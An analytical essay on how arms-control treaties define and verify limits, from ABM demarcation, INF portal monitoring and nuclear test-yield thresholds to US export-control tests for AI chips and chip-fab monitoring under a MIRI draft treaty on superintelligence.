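Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin settled the outline at Helsinki in March 1997, and officials from the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the texts that September. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) contains a deeming rule, a clause under which a fact that is easy to prove settles one that is hard to prove. Equipment "shall be deemed" not to have the forbidden capabilities, and not to have been tested in an ABM mode, if in all its tests:

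- the interceptor never exceeds 3 kilometres per second;
- the target never exceeds 5 kilometres per second;
- the target's range does not exceed 3,500 kilometres.

Under the rule, a slower defence was lawful if it stayed within all three limits, even if an engineer thought it might work against a strategic missile. A rival could follow the tests and measure the speeds, so the parties did not have to argue about the system's capability.

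For interceptors faster than 3 kilometres per second, the Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) keeps the two limits on targets but does not deem the systems lawful. Each government still had to decide for itself, using the 1978 definition, whether its fast interceptors complied with the treaty. The 3-kilometre-per-second threshold only determined which of the two texts applied, though some analysts misread it as a speed limit. The second text also bans space-based interceptors for use against shorter-range missiles, because they would be hard to tell from ABM interceptors, which the treaty already banned in space.

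The drafters closed several smaller gaps. A missile that had flown once against a ballistic target counted as an interceptor in all later launches, so a party could not fly it faster and claim to be testing something else. The parties also agreed to measure speed relative to the rotating Earth. Otherwise, they could have disagreed about the speed of the same flight by up to 0.46 kilometres per second, because the ground at the equator moves that fast.

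Russia had wanted to ban still faster interceptors, but the two sides agreed only to state their plans. In the Helsinki declaration, in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1997), both said they had no plans for land- or air-based interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometres per second or sea-based ones faster than 4.5. Either could change its plans but would have to tell the other.

The texts never took effect. They depended on a separate memorandum about which former Soviet states would inherit the ABM Treaty, and the Clinton administration never sent any of these documents to the Senate, where many members wanted to abandon the treaty. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from it, and it did so on 13 June 2002 (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

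Russia's doubts about basing the limit on demonstrated capability later proved reasonable. In November 2020 the US Navy's SM-3 Block IIA, an interceptor designed for use against shorter-range missiles, shot down a target built to imitate an intercontinental one. The interceptor already had this ability before the test. A rule based on testing would have prevented the demonstration and left the United States less confident in the system, but the interceptor would have been just as fast.

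### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having or making ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. The Soviet Union had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, at a plant in Votkinsk that also made the SS-25, an intercontinental missile the treaty allowed. The two missiles had very similar first stages.

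The Soviet Union wanted to keep making the SS-25, so negotiators wrote an exception for one stage that was "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile (Arms Control Association, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 1987). In return, the United States could station up to 30 inspectors at the plant gates, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant.

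The permitted SS-25 left the plant by rail in a sealed canister much like that of the banned SS-20. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-25's second stage was 3.07 metres long, against 2.87 metres for the SS-20's. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official US history, inspectors could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile and image its contents. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister of their choice opened.

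If a plant ships 80 missiles a year and ten of them are banned, opening eight at random would find at least one banned missile about two times in three. If only one were banned, the chance of finding it would be one in ten. The scanner could check every load, so it was at least as important as the openings.

The scanner, an X-ray system called CargoScan, did not work until nearly two years after the treaty took effect, because Soviet officials had to approve the equipment and its procedures. On 1 March 1990 the Americans asked to scan a railcar and the Soviets refused, saying they had not yet agreed the system was ready. The car sat in a building under American watch for more than a week. Then the Soviets moved it out, let the inspectors open its canister, and sent two more cars away unscanned. Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze. The Federation of American Scientists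 records that experts from both sides spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes, and that scanning began by the end of the month.

The Soviet Union received matching rights at a former rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Its inspectors checked vehicles carrying a missile stage or cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Most lorries from an ordinary factory could pass without inspection.

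Monitoring at Votkinsk worked because inspectors only had to determine whether an SS-20 was leaving the plant, and they could do so with a few measurements that did not reveal how the Soviet Union built the SS-25. Proposals to monitor chip factories have borrowed the idea for the same reason. But monitoring one plant's gate cannot detect a secret plant elsewhere, and it works poorly for goods small enough to fit in a pocket.

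### The range rule and the 9M729

The INF Treaty defined the range of a new ballistic missile as the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. For a new cruise missile, which flies on wings like an aircraft, the range was the distance it could cover before its fuel ran out. A cruise missile can make a short test flight with a full tank, so its test record is weaker evidence of how far it can fly.

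The rule for ballistic missiles was easy to check but easy to exploit. In 2012 Russia flew a new missile, the RS-26, about 5,800 kilometres, just past the INF Treaty's upper limit, and then flew it about 2,000 kilometres in later tests. One long flight was enough for the whole type to count as intercontinental, and so to be lawful under the treaty, although its most obvious use was against targets in Europe. The Pentagon said the Oreshnik missile that Russia fired at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024 was based on the RS-26.

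The dispute that ended the treaty was about a cruise missile, the 9M729. The United States had found Russia in violation in 2014, and its 2016 report, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017), stated that the missile "meets the INF Treaty definition". If so, every missile of that type was unlawful, as was every launcher used to test it. Russia said the range was below 500 kilometres. In January 2019 it showed foreign officers a canister and gave the range as 480 kilometres. The United States and its main allies did not attend, and a canister is weak evidence of how far a missile flies.

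Dan Coats, then US Director of National Intelligence, had explained the American case two months earlier. The treaty allowed either side to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked lawful on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The fuel rule would have exposed this if both sides had agreed on the facts about the missile. But the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and the United States would not publish the intelligence behind its finding.

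Russia in turn accused the United States of deploying missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, since warships used nearly the same launcher for interceptors and Tomahawks. The United States answered that the Romanian version lacked the necessary software and equipment and had never launched a Tomahawk. Russia also claimed that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, an unmanned vehicle that flies by aerodynamic lift and delivers weapons. The definition does seem to cover them if read literally, because it does not require the vehicle to be destroyed in the attack.

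Both sides suspended the treaty in February 2019 and it lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Sixteen days later the United States fired a Tomahawk from a land-based launcher of the same family as those in Romania. The test showed why a difference in software had not reassured Russia, though it did not prove that the Romanian launchers could have fired a Tomahawk. Tenisheva's *New Missile Crisis or No Real Change?* (2025) reports that Russia promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges unless the United States did, and that it dropped this promise in August 2025.

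### Space launchers and drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an understanding among exporting countries rather than a treaty. The seven largest Western economies started it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its strictest rules cover rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The weight was roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance reflected the size of the regions where members feared a missile war. Members should normally refuse to export these systems, though each government makes its own decision. They also have to account for trade-offs between weight and distance, since a rocket that carries 400 kilograms for 500 kilometres may still meet the limit by carrying 500 kilograms a shorter distance.

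The regime makes no exception for rockets that launch satellites. A space launcher needs the same engines, fuel tanks, stage separation and guidance as a long-range missile. The missile's main additions are a warhead and a heat shield to protect it as it falls back through the atmosphere. India's first Agni missile, tested in 1989, used a first stage from an Indian satellite launcher. The guidelines say they are not meant to impede national space programmes that could not contribute to weapons of mass destruction, but a programme with its own large rocket nearly always could. Countries that want to launch satellites have long complained that the regime reserves space for those that already have launchers, though they can still buy a launch from someone else.

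Large drones fell under the same rule because in 1987 an unmanned aircraft with that range and payload was most likely a cruise missile or a target for gunnery practice. The American MQ-9 Reaper can carry well over 500 kilograms, but it takes off from a runway and comes back. The rule treated it like a ballistic missile, while a crewed fighter that could carry far more was outside the regime. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to countries that the United States had turned down.

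The United States proposed a change, but the members decide by consensus and did not agree. In July 2020 the first Trump administration therefore announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as part of the less restricted category. Most cruise missiles fly faster than that, and the new policy did not loosen the rules for slower cruise missiles. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and said it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews those of crewed aircraft.

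The speed limit was a sensible way to separate a Reaper from a cruise missile, and any rival can measure an aircraft's speed. But the United States adopted the limit alone, by reinterpreting a rule whose text had not changed. Other members can now do the same, perhaps for rockets as well. One-way attack drones have also weakened the technical case for the limit since 2022. Many fly at less than 200 kilometres an hour, so a low speed no longer suggests that an aircraft is meant to return.

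### A cap of 150 kilotons

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbade underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, or 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The limit was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty restricted work on the largest new warheads but did not restrict most other testing. Critics called the limit far too high, since instruments of the time could detect much smaller explosions.

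Detecting an explosion was the easy part, but the treaty required each side to measure it. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, and analysts estimate its yield Y, in kilotons, from the magnitude they record:

magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

The constant a depends on the rock. It is about 4.45 at the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, where the rock is hard and old, and about 4.05 in Nevada, where hotter rock deep underground absorbs more of the energy. A lawful 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan therefore registers at about magnitude 6.1. An analyst who used the Nevada constant would calculate a yield of around 500 kilotons and report a gross violation.

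American analysts knew a correction was necessary but disagreed about its size, and through much of the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many seismologists thought the correction in use was too small and that the Soviet tests were consistent with the cap. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The scientists placed a cable in a nearby hole and tracked the shock wave as it spread and crushed the cable. A new protocol in 1990 allowed such measurements for larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December, two months after the last Soviet test.

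The parties also agreed in 1974 that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because designers cannot predict a yield exactly. This made the written limit less precise, but it kept small overshoots from becoming diplomatic crises.

### Why the test ban chose zero

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". During the negotiations the nuclear powers had considered exempting very small tests, which they valued for checking the safety and reliability of warheads, but they could not agree on a limit. Each country favored one that suited the experiments its own laboratories wanted to do: the United States about two kilograms of TNT equivalent, Britain some tens of kilograms, Russia about ten tonnes, and France a few hundred tonnes.

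France and the United States endorsed a complete ban in August 1995, and the others followed. JASON, a group of scientists advising the US government, had just concluded that very small tests would add little to confidence in existing American warheads. States without nuclear weapons also disliked a "comprehensive" ban that exempted the states that had them.

A limit of zero avoids an argument over numbers, but it still needs a definition. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Some atoms still split, so the experiment releases some nuclear energy. The United States considers these experiments lawful but bars itself from any test in which the chain reaction becomes self-sustaining, however little energy it releases. The treaty's text does not state this standard. American officials say the other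 nuclear powers accepted it during the talks, but sceptics in the US Senate doubted that Russia had.

| | 150-kiloton cap | Zero yield |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Most weapons tests | Experiments without a self-sustaining chain reaction |
| An outsider must establish | How big the explosion was | Whether there was a nuclear explosion at all |
| Easy to apply to | Tests well above or below the cap | Any test big enough for seismometers to identify |
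| Hard to apply to | Tests close to 150 kilotons | Tests of a few tonnes or less |

Under a zero limit, any confirmed nuclear explosion is a violation, so the parties don't have to argue about how the rock at the test site affects estimates of its yield. They may still dispute explosions too small for outsiders to confirm. But such explosions are much less useful for developing new weapons than the tests the cap allowed, which is a strong reason to choose a zero limit despite those disputes.

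### Accusations of very small tests

In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, said Russia was "probably" not keeping to the zero-yield standard. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and then said that Russia and China were testing in secret. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the American tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

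The most specific charge came in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nor test site on that date, and that it was almost certainly an explosion. China denied the charge.

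Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs the test ban's monitoring network, said the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. The network can reliably detect a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes or more, and both events were far below that level. He said the data alone could not establish their cause.

Both officials could be right about the data. If we stretch the formula for hard rock to such small events, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about five tonnes of TNT. That could be a mining blast, and earthquakes of this size are common. But DiNanno also accused China of decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. In ideal conditions this can weaken the signal about seventyfold, so a test of nearly 400 tonnes could produce the same magnitude, and the recording cannot show whether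 there was a cavity.

An earlier accusation had proved wrong. In August 1997 American officials suspected a nuclear test at Russia's Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya, because satellites had seen activity there and seismometers had recorded a small seismic event the same day. Closer analysis placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site and unrelated to the activity there.

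The test ban allows on-site inspections, which could look for a cavity or radioactive gas, but only once the treaty is in force. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) notes that the US Senate rejected it in 1999. China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

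Even an inspector would have trouble classifying the smallest tests. A subcritical experiment and one that just crosses into a self-sustaining chain reaction can use the same tunnel, the same explosives and nearly the same amount of plutonium, inside a steel containment vessel. The clearest difference is the number of neutrons released, which an instrument could count if it were close to the vessel at the right moment. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then in charge of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, offered to work with other countries on hosting observers at American subcritical experiments. Such visits could make the zero-yield limit observable, provided that Russia and China also let observers in.

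## Deciding which chips and which factories are covered

Apple's A14 phone processor and NVIDIA's H100 AI chip are both made with TSMC's 5-nanometre family of processes. TSMC is a foundry, a company whose factories, or fabs, make chips to other firms' designs. It uses the same kinds of wafers and machines for both chips. An inspector who visits such a fab can learn that it is able to make AI chips, but needs more evidence to tell whether it does. A treaty that restricted every fab of this kind would also restrict the supply of phones and laptops. If the treaty covered only finished AI servers, a party could build up a hidden stock of chips before anyone counted them.

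A drafter can define the covered chips by their performance, by the process node used to make them, or by presuming a chip is covered unless its manufacturer proves it harmless. US export rules use all three. A treaty could not simply copy those rules, but unlike any draft treaty, they have been tested by companies that have spent years trying to get around them.

### From wafer to server

A foundry starts from the customer's design file, which shows the circuits that multiply grids of numbers, the main arithmetic in AI. In principle, an expert could recognise an AI chip from this file before the foundry makes it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a US Commerce Department export-control rule, gives two reasons why this often fails. Contracts can forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's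 confidential design, and even with the file, it can be hard to work out how fast the chip will run.

Once the pattern is on the wafer, the best clue to a chip's purpose is its size. The A14, a phone processor, covers about 88 square millimetres. The H100, an AI processor, covers 814, close to the 858 that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A wafer therefore holds several hundred A14s but only about sixty H100s. The foundry knows the size and the process node from its own records. But some graphics and networking chips are also large, and a designer can split an AI processor into several smaller pieces of silicon, called dies, and join them later.

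AI chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made in different factories from the processor and consists of stacked memory dies joined by thousands of vertical connections. A packaging company mounts the stacks beside the processor on a shared base. Few products apart from AI chips and supercomputer processors need HBM, so an inspector can usually recognise an AI chip during packaging. Packaging also determines how many dies work together, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that a customer could order a die just under a limit and have a packaging company build it into a product that exceeds it.

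Even after a chip is packaged, its appearance may not reveal its speed. NVIDIA's H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, uses the same basic die as the H100 with much of the arithmetic circuitry disabled, so an inspector would have to test it to confirm its speed. The use is obvious once eight AI chips are linked in a server, but by then the parts may have passed through several companies in several countries.

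### Limits on a chip's performance

The United States first controlled AI chips by performance in October 2022, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called Total Processing Performance (TPP) and had a data link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second.

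TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second, in trillions, and b is the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. Datasheets usually count each step as two operations, so multiplying the datasheet speed by the bit length gives the TPP. NVIDIA's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It does twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Manufacturers also advertise higher speeds that assume the chip can skip zeros in the data, but the TPP definition excludes these.

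| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Link, GB/s | TPP per mm² | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |

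The 2022 limits were at or just below the A100's figures. Within weeks NVIDIA offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It computed as fast as the A100 and was slower only when chips exchanged data. American officials concluded that chips the rule didn't cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did, and in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old limits. The new limits no longer depended on link speed, so the A800 needed a licence too.

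The 2023 rule replaced the link speed with performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have sold small chips that each scored below the limit, and the buyer could have used more of them. The strictest category now covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or of 1,600 or more if the density is at least 5.92. A second category covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2.

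Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if they score below 4,800. Most gaming hardware is therefore exempt, but NVIDIA's RTX 4090 graphics card scores about 5,285, so NVIDIA made a slower version for China. The exemption also reintroduces a purpose test into a numerical rule, because it depends partly on how the seller describes the product.

NVIDIA then designed the H20 to stay below the new thresholds. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is below 3.2. But its memory delivers data faster than the H100's. A chip that runs a finished model often spends more time waiting for data than calculating, so the H20 is much better at inference than its TPP suggests. The US government imposed a separate licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, and agreed that summer to let sales resume.

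The rules changed again in January 2026, after President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to China. The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), officials now decide case by case, instead of presuming refusal, on licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. The US government takes 25 per cent, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.

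The change applies only to shipments from the United States. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the presumption of refusal still applies to the same chips shipped to China from another country. The H200 is still a controlled chip, with a TPP more than three times the threshold for the strictest category, but a Chinese company may be able to buy it lawfully.

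So far, the thresholds have followed products more closely than any estimate of danger. NVIDIA's engineers could design chips to meet each threshold because the exact number was in the rule. A treaty limit would create the same incentive to design to the number, although a treaty could count every chip above a low threshold instead of separating good chips from slightly worse ones.

A limit on each chip also doesn't restrict the number of chips, and seven H20s have a higher total TPP than one H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on someone being able to stop buyers from combining weaker chips, renting equivalent capacity in the cloud or diverting shipments through other countries, but provide no means of doing so.

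### Limits on the process node

Performance limits work for chips, but a lithography machine can print many different chips over its working life, so US rules for equipment refer to the manufacturing node instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) restricts machines that are essential for producing "advanced-node" chips. Logic chips, which do the calculating, fall in this category if they are made at a node of 16/14 nanometres or below, or by any process with non-planar transistors. Flash storage is included if it has 128 or more layers. For working memory, the limit was 18 nanometres until December 2024 and has since depended on the size and density of the memory cells.

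A non-planar transistor stands up from the silicon, usually as a thin fin, instead of lying flat. Transistor shape is a better test than the node label because an analyst can cut a chip open and see the fins under an electron microscope. It also catches some processes that the label alone would miss, such as Intel's 22-nanometre process, which used fins from 2011.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (the MIRI draft; Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines "advanced computer chips" as all chips made with a 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one. AI chips are a subset of these. The table compares the two node tests with the US performance rule.

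| Chip | US node test | 28-nanometre line | US performance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a car, 28 nm | Out | In | Out |
| Google's first AI chip (2015), 28 nm | Out | In | Out |
| NVIDIA V100 (2017), 12 nm | In | In | Out |
| Phone processor, 5 nm | In | In | Out |
| H100, 5 nm family | In | In | In |

The 28-nanometre threshold covers many ordinary products, because manufacturers still use that node for Wi-Fi chips, cameras, televisions and cars. The draft limits the effect by leaving trade in non-AI chips between its parties unrestricted. But a sale to a country outside the agreement would need authorisation, so carmakers there might have to wait for permission to buy controllers.

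Google's first AI chip is the best argument for drawing the line at 28 nanometres. It did 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which is a TPP of 736, so on paper about 22 of them would match an H100. It could run models but not practically train them. The V100 is more troubling because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020, yet each has a TPP of only 2,000, too low for the current performance rule to cover. If AI developers learn to do more with less computing, chips of that class will matter again. If the aim is to stop a rival from secretly making AI chips, the American node test probably provides almost as much security as the 28-nanometre line and leaves far more trade unrestricted, at least while the best AI chips depend on much newer processes.

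### Presuming that a chip is controlled

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die from TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. News reports traced the die to an order from the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC had followed the usual foundry procedure of relying largely on what the customer said about the chip.

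Under earlier American guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Officials found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits, so their January 2025 rule replaced this warning sign with a legal presumption. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or one with non-planar transistors, the chip is presumed to belong in the strictest performance category and to be meant for data centres. The presumption applies only to these manufacturers. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the node because the foundry can verify it immediately, and the transistor count because the foundry and the packaging company can check it together.

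WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), another law firm's summary, counts three ways to overcome the presumption:

- A designer that the US government has approved or authorised attests that the chip's TPP and density are below the limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
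- An approved packaging company makes the same attestation about the transistor count.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* names the approved packaging companies, including Amkor, ASE, Intel and Samsung.

The company can calculate the most transistors a die could hold by multiplying its area by the highest number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. Analysts measured a density of 134 million per square millimetre in the A14, an 88-square-millimetre phone processor. At that density, the A14 comes to about 12 billion transistors, well under the limit, and the H100 comes to 109 billion, although it actually has 80 billion. Any die smaller than about 224 square millimetres would pass without further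 work. A 16-nanometre process fits only about 29 million transistors per square millimetre, so a single die would need more than 1,000 square millimetres to reach the limit, and no standard machine can print one that big. The count includes all the dies in a package, so splitting a large chip into smaller dies does not avoid the limit.

Some harmless chips exceed the limit, such as Apple's M1 Max, a 2021 laptop processor with 57 billion transistors. Apple can use the route for trusted designers. A company counts as authorised if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or a listed US-friendly country, has no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and agrees to give the foundry information to pass on to the US government. A new designer in an unlisted country cannot use this route until it wins approval.

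The presumption is still in force. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that date a designer keeps its authorised status only if it has applied, and only for 180 days from its application. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748*, still contained the application procedure when checked in August 2026. Where the licence requirement applies is less clear. The 2025 text applied it worldwide, but the worldwide requirement came from a separate rule that the Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would not enforce.

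The wording also contains two apparent mistakes. In the version that the Bureau of Industry and Security republished in February 2025, one paragraph requires manufacturers to presume that a chip is controlled if its count is below 30 billion, but the rest of the rule makes sense only if "below" is read as "above". The higher limits for products without high-bandwidth memory cover 2027 and then 2029 onwards, so on a literal reading the limit drops back to 30 billion in 2028. The April 2026 amendment changed neither passage. An agency can tell companies what it meant, but a treaty party looking for a loophole could exploit either mistake.

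A treaty could borrow the technical tests more easily than the exceptions for trusted designers. Transistor count and the presence of high-bandwidth memory are physical facts that American and Chinese inspectors could check in the same way. The list of trusted designers, however, depends on which countries Washington trusts, and China would be unlikely to accept a treaty under which an American designer's word was enough but a Chinese designer's was not. The parties would need either to have an international body approve designers or to drop the exceptions and accept more inspections of large laptop and graphics chips.

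### Article VI of the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft's article on chip production, an inspection agency called the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring of every plant that produces or could produce AI chips. Monitoring would begin with the fabrication of logic chips and high-bandwidth memory and continue through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips are installed in a declared cluster. Scher and colleagues cite the inspectors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk as a precedent, but acknowledge that a chip's function is harder to tell from the outside than a missile's.

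If the agency cannot track what a plant makes, the plant must stop producing AI chips until it can. This removes the reward for obstructing inspectors, since a government that keeps them out loses the production. But the clause covers only AI chips, so a fab that turned inspectors away could keep running and claim to be making phone processors, and nobody could check. The clause would work better with a presumption like the American one, under which an unmonitored advanced fab counts as making AI chips unless its owner can show otherwise. That would be a heavy burden on a government that wanted to protect a fab making chips for its armed forces.

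The rules on trade are stricter for machines than for chips:

| Sale or transfer | To another party | To anyone outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of refusal |
| Machines for making AI chips | Only with the Executive Council's unanimous approval | Presumption of refusal |
| Other advanced chips, and machines for making them | Unrestricted under this article | Only with authorisation |

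Scher and colleagues justify the difference by how long each item lasts. AI chips are typically useful for a few years, while a fab can keep making new ones for much longer. They worry especially about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws. Since the Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, each could veto any sale of such chipmaking machines to the other or to a third country. The table's last row weakens this control. Many machines can make both AI chips and other advanced chips, so a buyer inside the agreement could order one for phone processors without approval, unless the annex meant to list the equipment covers machines by what they can do.

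The council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips. The cap is meant to let owners replace old chips and expand modestly while preventing a stockpile that would shorten breakout time. If the parties own chips equal to 12 million H100s and each chip lasts four years, they need 3 million a year as replacements. If the fabs made 12 million a year, the parties would double their stock in a little over a year, and one of them could then leave the treaty with its share.

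However, a cap on output leaves the chipmaking machines in place. A party that withdrew could switch the lines that make its phone chips to AI chips, perhaps within months if it had the designs ready and enough memory and packaging capacity. The 2015 Iran deal limited centrifuges as well as uranium for the same reason. Limiting advanced fabs would be much more expensive, because most of what they make has nothing to do with AI. A cap on high-bandwidth memory or on the packaging lines that attach it would do less damage to other industries.

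Scher and colleagues consider banning all new AI chips if monitoring proves infeasible. That would remove the risk of losing track of lawful chips, but the world would give up the benefits of new ones. Inspectors would also still have to visit fabs to confirm that they made no AI chips.

### Whether AI chips are easy to tell apart

In their notes on definitions, Scher and colleagues write that "there isn't a bright line that distinguishes AI chips from non-AI chips". In their notes on Article VI, they write that phone chips and AI chips made with the same process are "easily differentiated", because AI chips currently have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

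Both statements can be true, since it is easy to tell an H100 from a phone processor but hard to write a rule that sorts everything in between. The two suggested markers, matrix circuits and high-bandwidth memory, do not sort several real products clearly. The RTX 4090 has matrix circuits but uses ordinary graphics memory. Groq and Cerebras sell AI chips that keep data in memory on the processor itself and have no high-bandwidth memory. Fujitsu's A64FX, used in a Japanese scientific supercomputer, has high-bandwidth memory but is a general-purpose processor. Most new phones have small matrix circuits for handling photographs and speech. Khan (2020), in a report for a research centre at Georgetown University, counted AI circuits inside larger chips as AI chips too, and noted that AI programs can run on general-purpose processors.

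Speed distinguishes these products better than their components do. A phone that does 40 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 320, about a fiftieth of an H100's. For data centres, the draft relies on speed and adds up the capacity of all the chips in a cluster, so it doesn't need an exact line between types of chip. A cluster must be declared if its total is above 16 H100-equivalents and its chips could be used for AI, whatever the owner calls the chips.

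That solution doesn't work in a fab, because inspectors there have to decide which wafers to follow before anyone knows how many of the chips will end up in the same cluster. The draft leaves the decision to an annex that nobody has written. A workable annex would probably use a low TPP limit for finished chips and transistor count for unfinished ones, and treat high-bandwidth memory as a reason to look more closely rather than as a requirement for coverage. Gaming cards above the limit would then need tracking or an exemption, and an exemption would have to cap how many one buyer could accumulate.

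Small discrepancies would also need attention. *Article II*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rounds the H100's speed up to 990 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,840 instead of the paper's 15,824. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the same source, calls such figures best guesses. The difference is 0.1 per cent, but companies have already designed chips to within 2 per cent of a limit.

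### How few factories there are

Monitoring production is plausible mainly because so few companies can make these chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and think only two or three plants can run the process used for most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

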